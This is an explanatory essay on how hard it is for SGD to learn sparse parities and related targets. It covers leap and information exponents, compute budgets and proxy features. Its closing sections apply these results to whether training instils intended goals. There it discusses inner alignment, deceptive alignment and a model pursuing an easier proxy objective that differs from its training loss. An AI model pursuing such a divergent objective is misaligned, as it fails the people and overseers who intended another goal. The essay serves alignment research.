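A k-sparse parity has leap k. The target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ has leap 4, because its terms introduce one, two and four new inputs in turn. A rule that outputs +1 unless three hidden bits all agree equals $\frac12-\frac12(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$. This target has no single-input terms, but its leap is only 2.

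The conjecture that gives about $n^{k-1}$ steps for a pure parity covers all these targets. For a target of leap L, online SGD should need about $n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture requires the number of hidden bits to stay fixed as n grows, and it again allows exceptions for special coefficients. The table compares the estimated step counts for three targets with six hidden bits each, at n = 100 and ignoring constant factors.

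| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $n^5$ = 10 billion | $n^6$ = 1 trillion |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | $n^2$ = 10,000 | $n^6$ = 1 trillion |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 1 | $n$ = 100 | $n^6$ = 1 trillion |

A kernel method pays for the largest number of inputs in any one term, while SGD pays only for the largest jump between terms. In the 100-input experiment described earlier, the full target was

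$$x_1+x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_9+x_1\cdots x_{14}.$$

The target's terms add one, four, four and five inputs in turn. The loss fell in four drops, after roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps. By the same conjecture, a single parity of 14 bits would take about $n^{13}$ steps.

In their proof for Gaussian inputs, the exponent comes from how long the weights take to grow and how small the learning rate must be. When the target is a single product of L ≥ 2 hidden coordinates and the weights start at ±1/√n, the weight on each hidden coordinate grows at a rate set by the product of the other L − 1 hidden weights. This growth takes time of order $n^{L/2-1}$, with an extra logarithm when L is 2. The learning rate must be about $n^{-L/2}$ to keep the errors of single examples from swamping the growth. Dividing the time by the learning rate gives $n^{L-1}$ steps. For 100 inputs and L = 4, the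 time is 100 and the learning rate is 1/10,000, which gives a million steps.

If hidden-layer training stops a logarithmic factor too early in a network with at most about log n neurons, no choice of output weights reduces the squared error by more than about $\log n/n^L$. With 100 inputs and L = 4, this is roughly one part in 20 million.

For targets with several terms, the proof confirms that SGD finds the hidden inputs in stages. It gives the right total number of steps, but it gives the right timing for the shorter stages only if the learning rate changes between stages and the leaps grow from one stage to the next. In the experiments, a constant learning rate produced the same timing, and nobody has explained why. The matching lower bound, about $n^L$ queries when the inputs are bits, applies to learners that receive only noisy correlations with the label, not to SGD on single examples.

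### What the leap leaves out

The leap doesn't depend on how large the nonzero coefficients are. The target $x_1x_2x_3+0.01\,x_1$ has leap 2, while the pure parity $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3. But detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, which is also about how many the pure parity needs at $n = 100$ under the conjectured rate of $n^2$. The small term helps only when $n$ is much larger than 100.

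It is also not very informative when the number of hidden bits is large. Abbe and colleagues describe a target that adds a linear part, $\sum_i i\,x_i$ over the hidden bits, to a parity of some of them. This target has leap 1, and the linear part reveals every hidden bit and its position in the list, but the network still has to represent a parity of many known bits. They suspect that this would be hard for ordinary SGD, but do not prove it.

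Finally, the leap is defined for learners that use the label as it is. The target $y=x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_5$ has leap 4, but its square is $2+2x_4x_5$, so a learner that squares the label can find inputs 4 and 5 as a two-bit parity and then has only three inputs left to find. According to *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), an algorithm by Chen and Meka applies a similar transformation to the label when learning polynomials of a few hidden Gaussian directions. The transformation reduces the leap to at most 2, and the algorithm then learns from about n examples. In 2024, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro defined a version of the leap, the SQ leap, that allows for such transformations. Transforming the label doesn't help with yes/no targets, including pure parities, so they keep their full leap.

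### Targets with one hidden direction

The information exponent is the counterpart of the leap when inputs are Gaussian and the label depends only on the projection z of the input onto one hidden direction. It is the degree of the lowest nonconstant Hermite polynomial ($z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$, and so on) that correlates with the label. A target with information exponent s is the counterpart of an s-bit parity.

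Chen and colleagues estimate how many examples plain SGD needs. A random weight vector has an overlap of about 1/√n with the hidden direction, and the useful part of the average gradient is proportional to the (s − 1)th power of that overlap. The squared length of the useful part is therefore about $n^{-(s-1)}$, while the squared length of a single example's gradient is about n. Averaging m examples reduces the latter to about n/m, so the squared alignment of the averaged gradient with the hidden direction is about $m/n^s$. A random vector has a squared alignment of 1/n, so the gradient is useful only when m exceeds $n^{s-1}$.

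A learner can often do better by using information in the label beyond correlation. For example, the label $y=z^3-3z$ exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so the average of the inputs with labels above 2 points along the hidden direction. The generative exponent counts any information in the label, not only correlation, so it is 1 for this target, although the information exponent is 3.

This shortcut fails for the label $z^2e^{-z^2}$. The function peaks at z = ±1, so each smaller positive value fits two sizes of z, one below 1 and one above. These balance exactly, so the average of $z^2$ is 1 whatever the label, and the label first carries information at degree 4.

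| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples, plain online SGD | Examples, modified gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $n^3$ | $n$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $n^3$ | $n^2$ |

The last column follows from Chen and colleagues' theorem. When the hidden direction involves only q of the n inputs, with q well below √n, their method needs even fewer examples, about $q^s$, where s is the generative exponent. With n = 10,000, q = 10 and s = 4, it needs about 10,000 examples, compared with 100 million without the sparsity.

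Until recently, lower bounds for plain SGD on such targets assumed artificial noise or a modified algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that ordinary SGD, with one fresh example per step, needs about $n^{\max(s-1,\,1)}$ examples for a broad set of networks, where s is the information exponent. Each update to a neuron adds a multiple of the current input to its weights:

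$$w_T=w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,x_t .$$

If the multipliers $a_t$ did not depend on the data, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with the hidden direction would stay near 1/√n. Barzilai and Shamir show that this remains roughly true for the actual, data-dependent multipliers, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

Their argument applies to any network that first multiplies its input by a learned matrix, including deep networks and transformers, and allows any training method for the later layers. They also prove that standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions of a hidden direction from a polynomial number of examples. They describe these functions as an extension of parities to continuous inputs. These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who change the algorithm, or results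 for methods that reuse examples.

### When the inputs are not independent fair coins

A parity is much easier to learn if the input bits are biased. Suppose each switch is at +1 with probability 75% and the label is the parity of three of them. A hidden switch then matches the label 62.5% of the time, and any other switch only 53%. About a thousand examples are enough to tell the two rates apart, and that number hardly depends on n. Correlated inputs can help too. In a random walk, at most one switch flips between one example and the next, and the label changes only when that switch is hidden. With 50 switches, it takes about 92 flips on average for all three hidden ones to flip at least once. Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks*, report that efficient algorithms can learn even noisy parities from such data.

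SGD can also use the walk. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, trained a two-layer ReLU network to match changes in the label between consecutive examples. They proved that the network learns any function of k hidden bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to n, if k is fixed and every hidden bit has a non-negligible effect on the label. The procedure trains the layers separately and redraws the biases in between, and its step count grows like $\varepsilon^{-18}$, where ε controls the probability of failure.

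They also proved that ordinary losses lose this advantage when the batches are very large, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk discards the order of the examples. For parities, though, the bound implies that learning takes more than a linear number of steps only if k is at least 7 and the batch is larger than $n^7$, or about 780 billion examples for 50 inputs. With batches of one, SGD on the ordinary squared loss learned a five-bit parity from the walk, sometimes faster than with the special loss.

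### Evidence from tabular data

Edelman and colleagues tested whether their findings on sparse parities carry over to real data. They used 16 classification tasks with numerical features from a benchmark that Grinsztajn and colleagues assembled in 2022 to study why neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data. These tasks resemble sparse parities in that each column has its own meaning, many columns are uninformative, and the label can change abruptly as a feature changes. Edelman and colleagues trained on fractions of each dataset to see how much data the networks needed.

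Wider networks almost always did better, even on small datasets. Starting each neuron with weights on only a few features helped on some tasks, most clearly when the training set was orders of magnitude smaller than the original. In some cases the best networks beat tuned random forests, which combine many decision trees. Edelman and colleagues call this work preliminary and say that fair comparisons between neural networks and tree methods are hard to design.

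These results are better evidence for using wide, sparsely initialised networks than for the idea that real targets resemble parities. A decision tree usually splits on one feature at a time, and on a parity of uniform random bits no first split separates the labels. If random forests do well on a task, some features are probably informative alone or the inputs are far from uniform, and either would make the task much easier than a parity. The experiments did not measure how many features the labels depend on jointly, so they do not establish the leap of these tasks.

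### Deeper networks and transformers

In theory, extra layers do not remove the difficulty. The statistical-query bound depends on the number of weights, regardless of how they are arranged, and the leap conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth. Abbe and colleagues expect the conjecture to hold for other architectures too, unless the network is designed to imitate a different algorithm.

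The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Barak and colleagues successfully trained small transformers on small parities. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network with hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 64 neurons on a parity of five bits out of 50. The network learned nothing significant from independent examples, but with the same settings it succeeded when the examples came from a random walk. The leap conjecture predicts a cost of about $n^4$, or 6 million examples, so the failure is unsurprising if training stopped well short of that. Still, the two extra layers did not provide a shortcut in that set-up.

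Intermediate outputs can make a parity easier to learn where depth does not. In the language-model task of Amani and colleagues, the last output bit is the parity of 32 earlier bits, the 16 input bits and the 16 that the model chose freely. Predicting it from those bits alone would mean learning a 32-bit parity. But each pair of output bits includes the running parity, so each new parity depends on only three earlier bits. The running parities help in much the same way as the lower terms of a staircase. Even so, the model did not learn the three-bit rule from complete examples alone.

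## Would a hard goal-like target be learned eventually, given enough compute?

SGD should eventually learn a target that depends jointly on a fixed number of features, provided that no easier target fits the training data equally well. If one does, extra compute doesn't help. Learning the target may still take more compute than any developer can afford. If the number of relevant features grows with the size of the problem, the compute needed soon exceeds any realistic budget.

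Suppose n yes/no features describe each situation an AI system faces, such as whether a request affects a third party and whether that person has agreed to it. Training rewards an action if it fits a rule that depends jointly on k of those features. Will a developer who keeps adding training steps, neurons and data always end up with a network that follows the rule?

People ask this mainly because of the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

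### Possible goals and learnable goals

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist. He notes in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), makes the same distinction. For each goal, at least one possible agent pursues it, but a particular way of constructing agents may not be able to produce agents with every goal.

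A sparse parity is a clear case of that difference, because it is easy to represent but, as Singh and colleagues show, much harder to find through noisy gradients. A goal that training can't reach would therefore not be evidence against the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring that a pairing of goal and intelligence is likely because it is possible. The difficulty of learning a goal is one reason a possible pairing can be unlikely.

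These compute requirements matter only if the system has to learn its goal. In a system with a separate world model, planner and objective, a designer could write in any objective directly. *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by the writer Beren that machine learning tends to favour systems without a separate objective. These systems learn what to do directly from the reward, so they take less compute to run, but they have to learn any goal through gradient updates.

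*On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests that no efficient method may be able to learn human values from a polynomial number of samples. It also suggests that a rule for sorting all possible minds into safe and unsafe ones probably can't be learned, even approximately, because exponentially many features are relevant. For support, it cites Leslie Valiant's remark that theorists know how to learn only certain simple classes of functions in polynomial time.

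This is a conjecture, and Valiant's remark is about whole classes of functions, whereas the values of a given group of people are a single target. Parities make the worry more concrete because they are provably hard for learners that work from averages. But the proofs are about labels, so applying them to goals is reasoning by analogy.

### A fixed number of features

Sign SGD learns a $k$-sparse parity with about $n^k$ compute, which is polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is fixed. So a finite amount of compute is enough to learn a parity-like rule with fixed $k$.

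Given enough compute, a hard goal-like target would be learned eventually, but only by a network with suitable biases and activations, enough width and a steady supply of fresh data. Extra training steps alone aren't enough, because they can't average out the sampling errors of a small fixed dataset.

### What a very large budget buys

Estimates of the largest training runs go out of date quickly, so this section assumes a budget of 100,000 AI chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second for 100 days, or about $9\times10^{26}$ operations in total. Processing one example takes about six operations per weight, two for the prediction and four for the gradient, so the run can process about $1.4\times10^{26}$ weight-example pairs.

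Edelman and colleagues state a lower bound on this same product of weights, steps and batch size. The table applies it to 1,000 features, leaving out logarithmic factors. The third column gives the number of pairs below which training has at least an even chance of learning nothing about some rule of that size. The last column gives the number of pairs at which one ReLU neuron with equal starting weights on 1,001 inputs has a signal as large as its sampling error.

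| Relevant features k | Candidate sets | Pairs, lower bound | Pairs, one ordinary neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.1\times10^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^{10}$ | $3.1\times10^{12}$ |
| 6 | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | $3.4\times10^{14}$ | $3.5\times10^{17}$ |
| 8 | $2.4\times10^{19}$ | $6.0\times10^{18}$ | $1.4\times10^{22}$ |
| 10 | $2.6\times10^{23}$ | $6.6\times10^{22}$ | $2.8\times10^{26}$ |
| 12 | $2.0\times10^{27}$ | $4.9\times10^{26}$ | $3.3\times10^{30}$ |

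Going from 10 to 12 relevant features multiplies the number of candidates by about 7,400. By the lower bound alone, 10 features would take about 0.05% of the assumed budget, and 12 would take more than three times the budget. The ordinary neuron needs much more compute than the lower bound. It would take only about 0.01% of the budget for 8 features but about twice the budget for 10, and reliable detection would take perhaps ten times more. Even a budget a thousand times larger would not cover 12 features.

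At this size, each extra feature multiplies the number of candidates by about 90. If available compute doubled every six months, it would take over three years to grow enough for one more feature.

These figures apply to learners that work from averages over examples. With clean labels, Gaussian elimination would find the hidden set in about a billion steps. Exhaustive search would need about $5\times10^{24}$ operations for 10 features, since a wrong set is ruled out after two examples on average. Nobody has proved the lower bound for plain SGD with small batches, but no known result suggests that ordinary networks do better.

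Data would run out much sooner than compute. Dividing the last column by 1,000 gives the number of examples, which is about 3 billion for a rule with only 4 relevant features. A computer can generate unlimited parity examples, but 3 billion is a lot if people have to judge whether each action fits a goal. Wider networks with sparse starting weights would need fewer examples but more neurons.

If the number of relevant features k grows with the total number n, even slowly, the cost grows faster than any polynomial. When k is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, 1,000 features give 10 relevant ones and $10^{23}$ candidates, while a million features give 20 relevant ones and about $4\times10^{101}$ candidates. A rule that depends on 50 of 100 features has $10^{29}$ candidates, and its lower bound is about 180 times the assumed budget. For k above the order of log n, Shoshani and Shamir prove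 a similar result for any one fixed parity, in their particular set-up with a ReLU network and noisy gradient descent.

### Do goals give partial credit?

The calculation assumes that the rule behaves like a parity, so that changing any one feature reverses the right action whatever the others are, but few goals that people describe have this property.

An all-or-nothing reward can take far fewer examples to learn than a parity. Suppose training rewards an action only when ten conditions all hold, each corresponding to one of 1,000 yes/no features. If each condition holds half the time, independently, the reward arrives about once in 1,000 tries. Every rewarded example has all ten relevant features at "yes", while an irrelevant feature is at "yes" only half the time. After 20 rewarded examples, or about 20,000 examples in all, the chance that any of the other 990 features still looks relevant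 is about 0.1%. Learning the parity of the same ten features takes something like $10^{23}$ examples with an ordinary neuron.

Rules with exceptions are also much easier to learn than parities. For example, a system might have to approve a request if feature 1 is present, refuse it if feature 1 is absent but feature 2 is present, approve it if both are absent but feature 3 is present, and so on through ten features. A learner that uses only feature 1 is right 83% of the time. Once it has learned that feature, it can find the second among the cases where the first is absent, much as SGD learns a staircase function one feature at a time.

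Because of partial credit, training could also stop at a simplified version of the rule that looks almost perfect on average. In this example, a learner that uses only the first three features is right about 96% of the time. The other seven features affect only one case in eight, and the tenth matters in about one case in 500. The exceptions that the simplified rule misses might be the ones people care about most.

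Some targets, such as a rule that depends on a secret code, give little or no partial credit, because a code with one wrong digit works no better than a random one. Whether ordinary human goals contain parts like this is an empirical question, and the experiments on tabular data did not measure it, even for simpler targets.

### What the network already knows

The lower bound applies to learners that start with no information about which rule is correct. There are about $2^{78}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits of information. A sentence that names the ten features supplies all 78 bits, and so does a designer who sets the network's weights to the answer. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, an Alignment Forum post that explains the hardness of parities to AI safety researchers, points out the second case.

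The post compares learning a parity from examples to hunting for treasure with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder". The answer is true with probability $2^{-100}$ and random otherwise, so the box isn't worth a dollar even if the treasure is worth a billion. A language model that has read many mathematical texts might be able to recognise the task and work out the hidden set by reasoning, instead of relying on gradient updates from the examples. More generally, the post suggests that a well-designed curriculum, with richer examples and a different loss, could make the problem learnable.

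The post overstates its impossibility result by applying it to every architecture and batch size, because Abbe and Sandon designed a network on which SGD with a batch size of one learns any parity. But the post's main argument about prior knowledge doesn't depend on that claim. The standard argument that all hidden sets of a given size are equally hard to learn relies on starting weights that treat every input alike. A pretrained network has no such symmetry, so some rules may be far easier for it to learn than others.

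Pretraining can also help by reducing the number of candidate features. If it cut 1,000 candidates to about 50, there would be only 10 billion sets of ten. The compute would then be trivial, though an ordinary neuron would still need nearly 300 billion examples. Features in real data are also rarely independent and unbiased, and bias or correlation can make a parity much easier to learn.

It is less clear how much pretraining helps in practice. The pretrained language model in Amani and colleagues' experiment failed to learn its parities from complete examples. But the model was small by current standards, and the task used random bits, which its earlier training would hardly have prepared it for. Pretraining is much more relevant to a goal stated in ordinary concepts, such as honesty or consent.

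### An easier target may get there first

If an easier feature usually agrees with the goal, the network may learn that proxy long before it learns the goal. The proxy then weakens the training signal for the goal.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested this in *Complexity Matters* with parities and staircase functions. The label was a function of one group of input bits, the core feature. A simpler function of a separate group, the spurious feature, agreed with the label on a set fraction of the examples. They trained two-layer networks of width 100 on fresh data. In one experiment, the core feature was a parity of ten bits, and the spurious feature was a parity of four bits that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network learned the four-bit parity first and the ten-bit parity later.

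The network took longer to learn the target when the proxy was simpler or agreed with the target more often. A proxy nearly as complex as the target still slowed learning considerably. Raising the agreement rate made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. But even at 99% agreement, the network eventually fitted the target perfectly.

A short calculation by Qiu and colleagues explains much of this delay. With the logistic loss, each example pushes the network in proportion to the probability that it gives to the wrong label. A network that has learned only the proxy gives its answer probability a. That answer is right on a fraction a of the examples, where the push is 1 − a, and wrong on the rest, where the push is a. The average push is 2a(1 − a), compared with ½ for a network that knows nothing, so the signal for the target shrinks by a factor of

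$$4a(1-a).$$

This factor is 0.75 at 75% agreement, 0.36 at 90%, and 0.04 at 99%. The sampling noise shrinks too, and the number of examples at which signal equals noise rises by the inverse of the factor. A 99% proxy therefore requires about 25 times as many examples, which is less than the increase from one more relevant feature among 1,000. If the proxy failed only once in a million examples, the multiplier would be 250,000, which is more than the increase from two extra features.

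The proxy can get a head start even if it agrees with the target barely more often than chance. For an ordinary neuron with 1,001 inputs, the starting gradient towards a four-bit proxy is stronger than the one towards a ten-bit target if proxy and target agree just 50.00001% of the time. Such a proxy would be almost useless for predicting the label, but at the start of training its simplicity outweighs its inaccuracy.

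Learning the target doesn't remove the proxy. Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the two features, and at high agreement the proxy's neurons kept their weights long after the network had learned the target. At about 60% agreement, the proxy faded. They model the network's output as $\gamma_c$ times the target plus $\gamma_s$ times the proxy, which gives a loss of

$$-a\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-a)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),$$

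where φ is the function that turns a score into a probability. They describe the best $\gamma_s$ as going to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. Setting the slope to zero seems to give a different answer. The best $\gamma_s$ is log(a/(1 − a)) when the network hasn't learned the target and falls only to half of that when $\gamma_c$ is large. At 99% agreement, it falls from 4.6 to 2.3. In this model the target still decides every answer once $\gamma_c$ exceeds $\gamma_s$, but the proxy could take over on inputs where the network's grip on the target is weak.

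The order of learning also affects how well remedies work. Several methods train a first model briefly, use its mistakes to find examples where the proxy fails, and give those examples more weight. Qiu and colleagues found that this worked when the network learned the proxy well before the target, as with parities, but worked poorly on staircase functions, where the network learned both at the same time. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the proxy is right half the time, consistently reduced the network's reliance on the proxy. This requires knowing what the proxy is, or at least having data that separates it from the goal.

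A small network may never learn the target. The analysis suggests that neurons devoted to the proxy can get no gradient on the target's inputs, so if most neurons are devoted to the proxy, too few remain to learn the target. Real goals may share features with their proxies, whereas these experiments kept the two groups of inputs separate.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared ordinary networks with transformers on noisy parities of about half the bits in a block. Some datasets contained several such parities, each with its own length and accuracy. The transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn complex features that predicted the label well, even with a lot of data and many training steps. The ordinary networks overfitted more but improved steadily with more data.

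More resources sometimes made the transformers worse. In one comparison, test accuracy fell when Paren doubled the width factor, doubled the steps from 10,000 to 20,000 and raised the dataset from 8,000 to 240,000 examples. Training accuracy also stayed low on the large datasets, which suggests that the networks were learning more slowly rather than generalising worse. With 30 times as many examples and only twice as many steps, each example appeared much less often. When Paren scaled the steps with the dataset, keeping about 320 passes over each example, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

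The comparison between the two architectures is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width factor and used a different learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). It is still a reason not to assume that progress is steady as a developer scales everything up at once.

### When the loss can't tell two goals apart

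If the proxy agrees with the goal on every training example, then a = 1 and the factor 4a(1 − a) is zero. A network that has learned the proxy then gets no signal towards the goal, however long it trains. The same would be true if the goal were easy.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, described a general version of this problem in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. A trained model can pursue an objective that differs from the loss function it was trained on. He calls the task of making the two match the inner alignment problem. A model can get a perfect score in training while pursuing a different objective, if the difference never shows there.

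*How likely is deceptive alignment?* illustrates this with a simple classifier. The classifier is trained on two shapes, each always in its own colour, and then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, but the trained model consistently sorts by colour because that rule is easier to learn. If the intended rule were a parity and the alternative a single visible feature, the results above indicate that SGD would almost certainly learn the visible feature.

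An easier rule can even win when it fits the data slightly worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) recalls a result from the theory of Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible solution by how well it explains the data. For some kinds of model, including neural networks, the theory predicts that a simpler, less accurate solution can beat a more accurate, complex one. Roughly, each solution has a score of

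$$m\times\text{loss}+\text{complexity}\times\log m ,$$

where m is the number of examples and the lowest score wins. If a simple goal has a loss higher by 0.001 but a complexity lower by 100, it wins until there are about 1.4 million examples. *You Are What You Eat* argues that this is a problem for aligning powerful systems with human values, because many training datasets may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives.

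SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and it can need far more examples to learn a parity. A Bayesian learner that considered all sets of 10 features out of 1,000 would need around 80 clean examples to find the right one, while the ordinary neuron needs about $10^{23}$ with SGD. So for a parity-like goal, an easier rival could persist through far more data under SGD than the Bayesian score suggests. If the two goals differ in one training example out of a thousand, learning the intended one takes about 250 times as much training as it would without the rival. If they differ only in situations that arise after training, no number of training steps will separate them.
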